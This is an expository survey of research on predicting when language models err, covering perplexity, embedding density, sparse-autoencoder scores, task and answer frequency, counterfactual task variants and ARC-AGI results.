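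The same thing happens with text. After one word has appeared a few dozen times in a row, a model gives a probability close to 1 that it will appear again. Two thousand repetitions of "cheese" can therefore have a lower perplexity than any page of ordinary prose, and a rule that flags only high perplexity would pass them as familiar. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes a typicality test meant to fix this. The test accepts inputs whose average log-probability is close to the distribution's average, so it rejects inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable.

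Either version measures how unusual the wording is, but a plainly worded question can still be hard, such as "What is the 4,000th digit of pi?" *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a related score on mathematics problems: a model's average uncertainty about the next token as it processed the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted each problem 64 times. The rank correlation between its uncertainty about the prompt and its accuracy averaged 0.07 over three benchmarks, so the score was nearly useless for predicting which problems the model would get wrong.

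The likelihood of the answer is more informative in some settings, but it can be measured only once there is an answer. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that more probable answers were more often correct on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. On a test of following instructions, models without post-training often showed the reverse. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model accurately and confidently predicts some long enough sequence, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that the model fails to predict.

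### Density in an embedding space

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can use these lists to detect a paraphrase that shares no long n-gram with the original. If they embed every piece of the training corpus, they can measure how many pieces have lists similar to a new prompt's.

Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, made an early attempt to predict a model's performance on single questions in this way. They used a kernel density estimate:

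density at q = (1/n) × the sum of K(x, q) over all n training texts x

Here q is the embedded question, and the function K decreases as the distance between x and q grows. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance and the researcher chooses the bandwidth h. With h = 0.5, a training text at distance 0.5 contributes 0.61, compared with 1 for an exact copy. With h = 0.1, the same text contributes about four millionths. Only near-copies therefore contribute much when h is small, while texts on related subjects also contribute when h is large.

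In their main experiment, the researchers deliberately leaked test questions into the training data. They took 1,000 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase each one three times. They mixed different combinations of paraphrases and exact copies into about 100,000 other training questions, then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each mixture. Both paraphrases and exact copies raised the density of training data around the leaked questions, and the model answered more of those questions correctly.

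Adding an exact copy of a test question to the training data multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.9, according to the regression coefficient. That would raise a 50% chance of success to about 65%. Density also predicted accuracy (p < 0.001). This relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be weak, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues don't report how much of the variation in accuracy density explains. The experiment also had an unusual advantage, because the differences in density came largely from planted copies and paraphrases of the test questions.

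Natural differences in density had weaker effects. The team split the Pile into 3.5 billion overlapping 50-word pieces and measured density around three sets of texts, including passages from the Pile and MMLU questions. They compared density with the perplexity of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on these texts, rather than with its accuracy. They plotted only texts of similar length, because later tokens have more context and are easier to predict. For passages from the Pile, perplexity fell slightly as the density of the nearest neighbors rose. For MMLU questions, density had no reliable relationship with the perplexity of the question (p = 0.95) and a slight one with the perplexity of the correct answer.

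Kirchenbauer and colleagues came closer to testing whether models fail outside their training distribution when they removed all the fine-tuning questions in one broad subject area and tested the model on that subject. Density fell as expected, indicating greater distance from the fine-tuning data, but accuracy didn't show the predicted drop. Its changes were small and inconsistent, and removing mathematics seemed to affect biology most. The researchers call the result inconclusive, and Llama 2's pretraining data presumably covered all these subjects anyway.

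#### The choice of coordinates

A deeper problem is that density, even if researchers could measure it perfectly, depends on how they choose to describe the data. Suppose a factory cuts square tiles with sides between 1 and 3 cm, every length equally likely. Measured by side length, small and large tiles have the same density. Measured by area, the density is 1/(4s) for a tile with side s, so it is three times as high for the smallest tiles as for the largest. This happens because density is probability per unit of range, and squaring the lengths spreads the large tiles over a wider range of values.

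Changing coordinates divides the density at each point by the factor by which the change stretches the space there. Le Lan and Dinh use this to show that one can usually find coordinates in which the density is the same everywhere, so that nothing counts as an outlier. One can also find coordinates that reverse the original ranking of points by density. The typicality test fails in the same way. Their argument applies to embeddings because these are continuous. It doesn't affect the probability of a string of tokens, because relabeling separate items doesn't stretch anything.

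Whether a prompt has a low density therefore depends on the embedding model as well as the prompt. The measure may still be useful if the embedding places texts close together when a language model processes them similarly, but that assumption needs to be tested against the language model's errors.

#### Similarity and accuracy

Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) ran such a test shortly before LMD3, in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*. For three models of up to about 7 billion parameters, they measured similarity to the training corpus using word statistics, embeddings and perplexity. Across the tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a broad benchmark, no similarity measure had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Within tasks, the questions that Pythia answered correctly were no closer to any document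 in the Pile than the ones it got wrong. Yauney and colleagues call similarity a common but misleading "post-hoc justification for performance".

They did find a relationship when they held the task fixed. They had models sort forum posts by topic, then translated the same posts out of English, the main language of the Pile. Accuracy fell gradually as they translated a larger share of each post. This is decent evidence that distance from the training text matters in itself, because the posts were no harder to sort in French than in English for someone who reads both. But when they asked whether each post had been written before or after noon, accuracy dropped to chance, even though the posts were as similar to the training text as before.

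Later work has mostly used embeddings to shortlist training texts for closer inspection. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) embedded all the post-training data of the open model Olmo 3 and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They then used a language model to check whether the closest matches were semantic duplicates, meaning that learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the programming-contest problems in their CodeForces test set. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

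Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on different kinds of neighbors. Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other. Fine-tuning on the non-duplicates with the closest embeddings barely changed accuracy. Training texts helped when they shared a method of solution with the problems, which embedding distance indicated only roughly. Between 60% and 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates.

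Comparisons across tasks can also mislead. In the study, easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate in the training data, so a model that does better on problems with duplicates may do so partly because those problems are easier. Counting how often particular tasks and answers appear in the training data can separate the effects of duplication and difficulty more cleanly than a general measure of similarity.

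### Activity inside the model

The last kind of measure is based on how the model processes a prompt. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to reconstruct the model's internal list of numbers for a token by combining a few patterns, called features, chosen from thousands. Because it learns from the lists the model produces on ordinary text, unusual lists should be harder to reconstruct or should require rare features.

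Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine both signs of strangeness in an "energy score":

energy = (reconstruction error / s) + the sum over features of z × ln((1 − p)/p)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on training text, z is how strongly a feature is active, and p is how often it is active on training text. A feature active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength, while one active half the time adds nothing.

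To create a clear case of out-of-distribution text, researchers trained a small model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos, and then added typos to new stories. When every word had a typo, the model's activity involved nearly 30% more features. The average energy score was 527.9 for clean stories, 568.7 for stories with typos in half the words, and 600.4 for Shakespeare.

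The score separated clean from altered stories with an AUROC of 0.815 when 20% of words had typos, and 0.999 when 80% did. AUROC here is the chance that a story with typos scores above a clean one, so it measures how well the score detects unusual inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats detecting unusual inputs and detecting wrong answers as two related problems, but an AUROC for one can't be used as an AUROC for the other.

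Suresh and colleagues connect typos with wrong answers, but only on average. When they put typos in 5% of the words in MMLU questions, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model. In Llama, the number of active features rose with the typo rate. Accuracy could fall and the feature count could rise together even if the count didn't help predict which questions the model gets wrong at a given typo rate. The typo rate was also a poor guide to how much accuracy GPT-4o mini lost, since the first 5% of typos lowered its score more than the increase from 5% to 75% did, and it still scored 68.8% at the higher rate.

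*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that detectors of this general kind look for unusual internal features rather than checking whether an input came from the training distribution. That could be an advantage for predicting failures, since a model's errors depend on how it processes a prompt, not on where the prompt came from. But the processing can be unusual in more than one way. On the stories with 20% typos, the energy score had almost no correlation with two older measures of strangeness, the model's uncertainty and the distance of its activity from the average (absolute correlation below 0.09 for both). Yauney and colleagues likewise found that their measures of similarity to the training text didn't significantly correlate with each other. A prompt can therefore be far from the training data on one measure and close to it on another.

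## Predicting errors from how common a task and its answer are

Measures of how close a prompt is to the training text, including density scores, mostly predicted wrong answers poorly. An alternative is to predict errors from how common the task and its correct answer are in ordinary text. If errors rise steadily as either becomes rarer, a forecaster only has to rank tasks and answers by frequency, without drawing a boundary around the training distribution.

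### Why a common answer can beat the right one

Because of its pretraining, a model tends to answer a request with the continuation that is most probable given the prompt. Bayes' rule splits that probability into two factors:

P(answer given prompt) is proportional to P(prompt given answer) × P(answer)

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate answer fits the prompt. The second, the prior, measures how common the answer is in text generally.

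One example is rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. People use it in online forums to hide spoilers. It turns "otters" into "bggref" and "others" into "bguref". If a user asks a model to decode a sentence about the need to collaborate with "bggref", only "otters" matches the encoded word. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, "others" would therefore have a likelihood of zero and the prior would make no difference.

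But a network's estimates are rarely perfect. Suppose it estimates that the letters favor "otters" over "others" by only 10 to 1, while "others" is 100 times as common in such a sentence. Multiplying the two ratios gives 10 × 1/100 = 1/10, so the network favors "others" by 10 to 1. If more training raised its estimate from the letters to 1,000 to 1, it would favor "otters" by 10 to 1.

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, made exactly this mistake in a test by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*. They do not claim that a model computes the two factors separately, only that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it did. From this they derive three predictions:

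- **Answers:** a model will make more errors when the correct answer is improbable text, even if the task has only one correct answer.
- **Tasks:** a model will make more errors on rare tasks than on common ones of equal complexity. It has seen fewer examples, so its likelihoods are less accurate.
- **Inputs:** an improbable prompt will sometimes cause errors too, but less reliably. It matters mainly when the model needs experience with that particular input, such as a person's name when the question is their birthday.

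If the last prediction is right, it would help explain why measures of the prompt predicted errors so poorly. All three predictions are comparisons, so a correct answer to a rare question doesn't refute them. But it would count against the theory if models did equally well on common and rare answers and still made many errors.

### Testing the predictions

McCoy and colleagues started with 100 sentences from a news site. They made a less probable set by having another language model replace some words with unlikely ones of the same length, then made a third, even less probable set by shuffling the words in the second. They measured probability with GPT-2, a much older model, so the ranking did not depend on the answers of the models they were testing.

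GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences from rot-13, but only 13% of the shuffled ones. When the task was to put a reversed list of words back in order, its accuracy fell from 97% to 53%. The researchers also changed single words by hand, which produced the otters example. In another case, GPT-4 changed "beige responsibility" to "big responsibility". On these altered sentences, it gave the common word more often than the correct one.

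Comparing rot-13 encoding with decoding controls for difficulty especially well. The two are the same operation, because moving a letter 13 places forward or back in a 26-letter alphabet gives the same result. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and encoded only 21% of them correctly. The difference is that decoding produces English, while encoding produces strings like "bggref".

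The researchers compared common and rare variants of tasks. They counted how often the ciphers and sorting tasks were mentioned in C4, a public collection of web text. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows.

| Task | More common variant | Rarer variant |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | shift of 1: 82% | shift of 2: 2% |
| Make a word from a list of words | from first letters: 76% | from second letters: 3% |
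| Apply a formula to a number | × 9/5 + 32: 33% | × 7/5 + 31: 0% |
| Sort words | alphabetical order: 80% | reverse order: 32% |

Sorting in reverse alphabetical order may simply be harder than sorting alphabetically, for people as well. McCoy and colleagues partly checked this with numbers. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in C4 as its reverse, but texts mention ascending and descending order for numbers about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions, with 82% and 80% accuracy.

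The ciphers are the clearest case because all 25 possible shifts need the same procedure. The three most common shifts in C4 are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages for each of these and under 3% for every other shift. These scores imply an AUROC of at least 0.86 for a rule that ranks the three common shifts above the rest. A rule that ranks smaller shifts as easier gets roughly 0.8, since two of the common shifts are small. Unlike the frequency rule, it wrongly ranks a shift of 2 as easier than a shift of 13.

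Even here, the counts don't perfectly predict accuracy. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have a different mix of documents from C4.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested counting with pairs of numbers one or two apart, where one occurs at least twice as often as the other in the C4 web corpus. The models counted lists of both lengths, and their accuracy was much higher for the common numbers, although the average list length was the same. This doesn't necessarily mean they counted those lists better, because a model that guesses round numbers when it is unsure will be right more often when the answer is round. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29.

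#### Was it an advance prediction?

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), adds Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. All three came out after the preprint had made the hypotheses public, so this is a stronger test than the original. Across five tasks and five models, the probability of the answer had a significant effect in all but two cases. In one of those cases, Gemini decoded every cipher incorrectly.

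Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, though its accuracy still peaked at 13. The forecast therefore depends on what counts as one task. For GPT-4, "decode a shift of 8" was nearly a separate task from "decode a shift of 13". Claude 3 seems to have learned something closer to shift ciphers in general, which is a much more common task than any one rare shift. No one could have predicted from the corpus counts alone which model would learn the more general task.

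Ranking by answer probability is also hard in practice, because someone who asks a model to decode a message usually doesn't know how probable the message is. She should expect errors if she knows it is a password, but often she would need the answer to make the prediction. Judging how common the task is doesn't require knowing the answer.

GPT-4's scores on an equal mix of ordinary and shuffled sentences imply that the probability of the answer predicts the model's errors with an AUROC of about 0.72. That is useful, but the researchers chose sentences that were far apart in probability, and a typical batch of questions would vary less.

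### Numbers and facts

Researchers had already found that models do worse on rare material, but they had not derived this from the training objective. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave arithmetic questions to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile and compared the model's accuracy on the most frequent and least frequent tenths of the numbers.

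With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the tenth of numbers most common in its training data than on the rarest tenth. Even the rare numbers occurred millions of times in that data, so a yes-or-no test of whether a number appeared there would have missed this gap.

The study does not settle whether frequency caused the differences in accuracy. Keeping the first factors below 100 and averaging over many second factors does not separate frequency from difficulty, because small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply. Accuracy was more than 20 points higher for 24 than for 23, which is similar in size, but many people would also rather multiply by 24. When the task was converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the accuracy gap disappeared once the prompt contained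 enough examples. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say that confounders may remain.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied factual questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, and did more to rule out other causes. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly with around ten such documents, and over 55% with ten thousand.

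Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest documents, which shows that these questions were not confusing. But the people could see a relevant text, so their accuracy is weak evidence about whether rare facts are harder to remember. A better check was to count documents that mention only one of the two names, such as Dante without Florence. When few documents contained both names, these single-name counts no longer correlated with accuracy, so it wasn't enough for either name to be common on its own.

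The researchers then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, and trained another after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had less training overall, but the drop is good evidence that the documents themselves mattered. Accuracy fell even though the method for counting relevant documents was crude. In a manual check, only a third of the documents it counted contained enough information to answer the question.

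Kandpal and colleagues also counted documents relevant to the same trivia questions in five separately collected corpora, and the rank correlations between the counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. A forecaster may therefore be able to use a public corpus as a reasonable substitute for undisclosed training data, at least for facts of this kind.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, still treats rare facts as a source of failures in deployed systems. Facts that occur only once in the training data are the extreme case. However, a model that can look up documents depends much less on what it remembers, so a forecast based on how often facts occur in the training data has to specify whether the model can search.

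### What reasoning training changed

GPT-4 is long obsolete, and it had to answer most of these questions without working through them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, on a subset of the earlier tasks.

On the cipher task, o1's accuracy was 92% for the most probable sentences and 47% for the least probable. It was far more accurate than GPT-4, but the probability of the answer separated its successes from its failures about as well as it did for GPT-4. On an equal mix of high- and low-probability sentences, o1's scores imply an AUROC of about 0.77.

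The effect of task frequency had mostly disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% when making words from first letters and 99.9% when making them from second letters. Scores that high can hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with i, o1 was again substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. The gap between ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12 also returned when the messages were less probable.

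The cipher comparison has a flaw, though. Moving a letter 13 places backward or forward gives the same result, so a model that shifts in the wrong direction will still decode rot-13 correctly, but not a shift of 12. This could produce a gap even if frequency had no effect, but it can't explain GPT-4's success with shifts of 1 and 3.

OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden but reported its length. For ciphers and second-letter words, o1's reasoning was far longer on the rare variant than on the common one, even where its accuracy was nearly the same on both. Rarity can therefore increase how much a model reasons without causing many more errors. Length barely differed between variants on the other three kinds of task.

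These results fit the Bayes'-rule account. Working letter by letter should improve the likelihoods and so reduce the prior's influence on the answer. The account predicts that the effect will keep shrinking on easy tasks and return wherever a model is uncertain.

Later evidence is more mixed. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, processed text with a shift of 12. At best, it got 36% of natural texts and 20% of random ones exactly right. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) uses shift ciphers to test a method for writing better instructions, with several large models and some small reasoning models. The method helped most with the less common shifts, so models may fail at rare tasks partly because a short prompt doesn't get them to use a procedure they could carry out.

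*Pattern over Pixels* (2026) examines a related bias in models that write code from images, which tend to complete a usual pattern instead of following the picture. ChatGPT-5.3 answered 56% of the examples without reasoning, and 93% of those answers showed the bias. For both this model and Codex-5.3, another OpenAI model, the bias was much less common in answers with longer reasoning. But the models set the length of their own reasoning, so the examples that got longer reasoning may have differed from the rest in other ways. Direct reruns of the cipher and sorting tests on the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find, and it is uncertain how much of the effect remains in those models.

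### Separating rarity from difficulty

The most direct way to separate rarity from difficulty is to keep the task the same and change only how often it occurs in training. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) did this by inserting invented tasks into the pretraining data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters.

In one task, the researchers gave 100 random tokens a hidden order, and the model had to compare two of them. In the other, it had to add numbers with totals that wrap around, as on a clock. The researchers inserted examples at rates from about a thousand per training batch to one every ten batches, and held out half the possible questions for testing. Models did better on the test questions when the task had been more frequent in training. Larger models also learned the tasks at lower frequencies than small models did. Because the questions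 were the same at every frequency, difficulty can't explain the effect of frequency.

Huang and colleagues explain the role of size with a simple mathematical model in which each task consists of features of decreasing importance. The value of learning a feature is

value = frequency of the task × importance of the feature

A network with room for N features eventually learns the N most valuable ones, where a feature's value is its importance multiplied by its task's share of the data. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and each task has features of importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The rare task's best feature has a value of 0.05, which falls between the common task's fourth feature (0.95/16, or about 0.059) and its fifth (0.038). A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains. It needs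 room for a fifth to learn the rare task's main feature.

So no single frequency can mark the point where models start to fail. The threshold depends on the size of the model and on what else is in the data. The spacing of examples during training also matters, and a corpus count doesn't record it. When the researchers inserted the same total number of examples in widely spaced bursts, the models learned the task less well, apparently because training on other text between bursts partly undid the learning.

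Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell how much frequency adds to predictions of error. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 46 language models and 142 people short questions about everyday events. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the respondent must choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", but both people and models often chose "warmer".

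The people answered 71% of questions correctly on average. Across types of question, their accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, favored the right answer. Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for two measures of rarity: how common the question's three-word sequences are, and how improbable the text is under GPT-2. These controls barely weakened the item-by-item match between models and people (the regression coefficient went from 0.027 to 0.026), so simple measures of rarity do not explain why the same questions are hard for both. This result does not show how well rarity alone predicts a model's errors.

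The soup mistake still looks like a prior outweighing the evidence, since stories in which someone turns on a stove usually end with something getting warmer. Counts of three-word sequences would miss this pattern because it spans several sentences. But if people make the same mistake, training on next-token prediction isn't needed to produce it, and asking a few people might predict the model's error just as well. Asking people would work less well for the strongest models in the study, DeepSeek-R1, which scored 90%, and GPT-5.2, which scored 87%. Their answers resembled people's less because they avoided many of the common mistakes.

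## Altered and newly invented tasks

Researchers can count how often a task occurs only if they can search the training text, and developers of commercial models rarely allow that. Researchers can instead create a rare task by changing one convention of a task that models do well, so that the new version must be scarce in any large collection of text. They predict before testing that accuracy will fall. If the steps of the solution stay the same, a model that has learned the general procedure should do about as well as before, while one that has learned habits specific to the common version should do worse. The Bayes'-rule account of errors also predicts more mistakes on rare variants of a task.

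### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested altered versions of 11 tasks. They describe a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the question and w stands for the conditions under which someone answers it. An altered task, which they call counterfactual, keeps the function and changes w. The altered version must be less common in the training data than the usual one, but it can still appear there, so their forecast concerns low density rather than lack of support.

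In their addition task, w is the number base. People normally write numbers in base 10, where the 3 in 36 stands for three tens. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and the 3 stands for three nines. Adding 36 and 47 in base 9 takes two steps:

1. Six plus seven is thirteen, which is one nine and four left over. Write 4 and carry 1.
2. Three plus four plus the carried one is eight. Write 8.

The answer is 84, whereas the same digits would give 83 in base 10. The method of adding columns and carrying is the same, except that the carry happens at a different column total.

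Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to work through 1,000 two-digit sums step by step in each base. It got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. On an equal mix of the two, a rule that ranks base 10 above base 9 has an AUROC of about 0.84 at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is higher than for most of the measures of closeness to the training text.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a base's rarity matters more than its distance from base 10. Bases 9 and 11 are next to 10 but seldom used, while programmers often use 8 and 16. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, against 56.5% in base 11. The researchers tested four models, each with and without a request to work step by step, and in seven of those eight combinations the model scored higher in both common bases than in either uncommon one. These results mostly support a more specific prediction than "altered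 tasks are harder", although the researchers judged how common the bases are without counting them in any corpus.

The ranking held up less well on longer numbers. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4 got 83.4% of sums right in base 10 but only 9.1% in base 16, which put base 16 below base 9 (14.6%).

Most of the other alterations also lowered GPT-4's accuracy. In this selection it again worked step by step.

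| Task | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what a program prints | lists numbered from 0: 73.5% | lists numbered from 1: 24.8% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | normal setup: 87.8% | knights and bishops swapped: 53.6% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | normal rules: 100% | one rule inverted: 61% |
| Name a note in a famous melody | C major: 64.3% | other keys: 44.9% |
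| Judge whether a conclusion follows | premises mostly true: 98.8% | premises against common sense: 82.7% |

The chess score on the altered board is close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The logic score fell least. Wu and colleagues had made the premises false by replacing words in existing problems, and they suspect that a model could take a shortcut by putting the original words back.

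In one exception, Google's PaLM-2 did better on the altered task than on the original. It scored 84% at working out the positions of objects from compass directions with the normal compass, and 95% with north and south swapped. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training text may contain many swapped maps because some plotting software has an upside-down vertical axis. That may be right, but it explains the success only after the fact. GPT-4 was presumably trained on text about the same software, yet the same swap lowered its score from 98% to 71%.

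Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they expect that people could do the altered tasks given enough time, though perhaps not under time pressure. All four models are long obsolete, and a current model with a programming tool could write a short program that adds in any base. For letter analogies, both a human comparison and recent scores are available.

### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

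In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on several kinds of analogy without any worked examples. In one kind, the solver is told that abcd becomes abce and must say what ijkl becomes. Most people answer ijkm, because the change replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Webb and his colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text.

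Critics suspected that the model relied on the usual order of the alphabet, which appears throughout the training text. In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West used an invented alphabet and widened the step from one letter to two. They argued that a model with a general ability should handle both changes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet out of place, and in one condition replaced the letters with symbols.

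Suppose the new alphabet begins x k d p w b. If x k d becomes x k p, then d p w becomes d p b. The rule is the same as with the normal alphabet, but the solver has to consult the new order each time. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse on scrambled alphabets than on the normal one. People did comparably well on both, which suggests that scrambling does not make the puzzles much harder in themselves.

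Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, accepted that scores fell but disputed the critics' explanation, attributing the drop to poor counting instead. To move along an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to find a letter's position and count from there. People can do this by running a finger along the list, but language models of the time were bad at counting. GPT-4 solved the scrambled puzzles at roughly the human level when it could write and run code to count, but did as badly as the critics had found when it couldn't.

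Lewis and Mitchell partly answered this by separately asking the models which letter comes next in each invented alphabet. The models were usually right. But a puzzle requires several such lookups, and a model that gets each one right 90% of the time will get four in a row right only about 66% of the time.

I think both sides can be partly right. With the normal alphabet nobody has to count, because everybody knows that m follows l. Scrambling it takes away that memorized order and also adds some work. The forecast of a drop was right whichever explanation is correct, so the drop alone could not show whether GPT-4 was bad at analogies, at counting, or at anything it had not seen often.

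Recent scores are much higher for at least some models. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave each of five models 1,200 puzzles in one scrambled alphabet, half with steps of one letter and half with steps of two.

| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
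| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In an earlier experiment by Webb and colleagues, people solved 51.5% of the puzzles with steps of two. Four of the five models scored higher than that.

All the puzzles used the same unfamiliar alphabet, yet accuracy varied a great deal between them. Qwen solved 3% of the two-step puzzles that required it to repair a faulty sequence, and about 75% of the rest. The alphabet's unfamiliarity can't explain that difference. The kind of operation predicted Qwen's errors much better, although the hardest operation differed between models. Long and colleagues did not test the models on the normal alphabet, so their scores don't show how much of each model's remaining error comes from the scrambling. The puzzle design has also been public since 2024, and some developers may have trained on similar puzzles.

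### Disguised names and changed numbers

A cleaner alteration would leave the amount of work unchanged. Planning problems allow this because a planning program works the same way whatever things are called. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built PlanBench, a set of planning tests that includes Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacked blocks. In a version called Mystery Blocksworld, they replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words, so "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The prompt still includes each action's requirements and effects, and each problem has the same solution as the original, with the actions renamed.

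GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the disguised ones. In 2024, the reasoning model o1-preview solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones. Longer solutions might explain the Tower of Hanoi results, but they can't explain these gaps. However, the new words have meanings of their own, so a reader has to keep ignoring what "feast" normally means. Meaningless strings of letters would remove that interference, though they would be harder to remember. The o1-preview result also predates most of the progress in reasoning models.

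Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, made an even smaller change, varying only the two numbers in a short problem: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers used no number above seven and asked each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. Its accuracy was steady on control questions about the same families, such as how many girls there are in total, so it could handle the arithmetic and the wording.

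Early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did better on average, but their results still varied widely between versions. These models are also now old. The variation is good evidence that models are unreliable even when difficulty is constant, but weak evidence that the training distribution is the cause. Nobody used the rarity of the number pairs to predict which ones would fail, and it is hard to see why a family with four sisters should lie outside the training distribution when a family with three lies inside it.

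### ARC-AGI as a standing forecast

Altered tasks start from familiar ones, but in 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, designed puzzles meant to be new to any solver. Each puzzle in ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI, shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. The puzzles need little knowledge beyond ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the test puzzles are secret. Chollet thought that language models mainly reuse patterns from their training data, and that larger models would still be unable to solve tasks nobody had prepared them for. This view implied in advance that language models would score low on ARC-AGI, so each new model was another test of it.

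For about five years Chollet was largely right. GPT-4o, one of the leading models of 2024, scored around 5% on ARC-AGI-1. Then in December 2024 a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5%, using a great deal of computation. Chollet accepted that this was a real advance and made a more specific forecast that o3 might score under 30% on the upcoming ARC-AGI-2. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the next spring scored about 3% on that test.

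ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for less than two years. The organization behind the tests runs an annual contest in which systems must work offline on limited hardware. The best entry in 2025 scored 24% on the hidden puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). On December 6, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25%. ARC Prize (2025) had attributed the earlier gains to reasoning models and then to "refinement loops", in which a program repeatedly tests and revises a candidate answer. Neither explanation depends on the puzzles having become more common in the training text.

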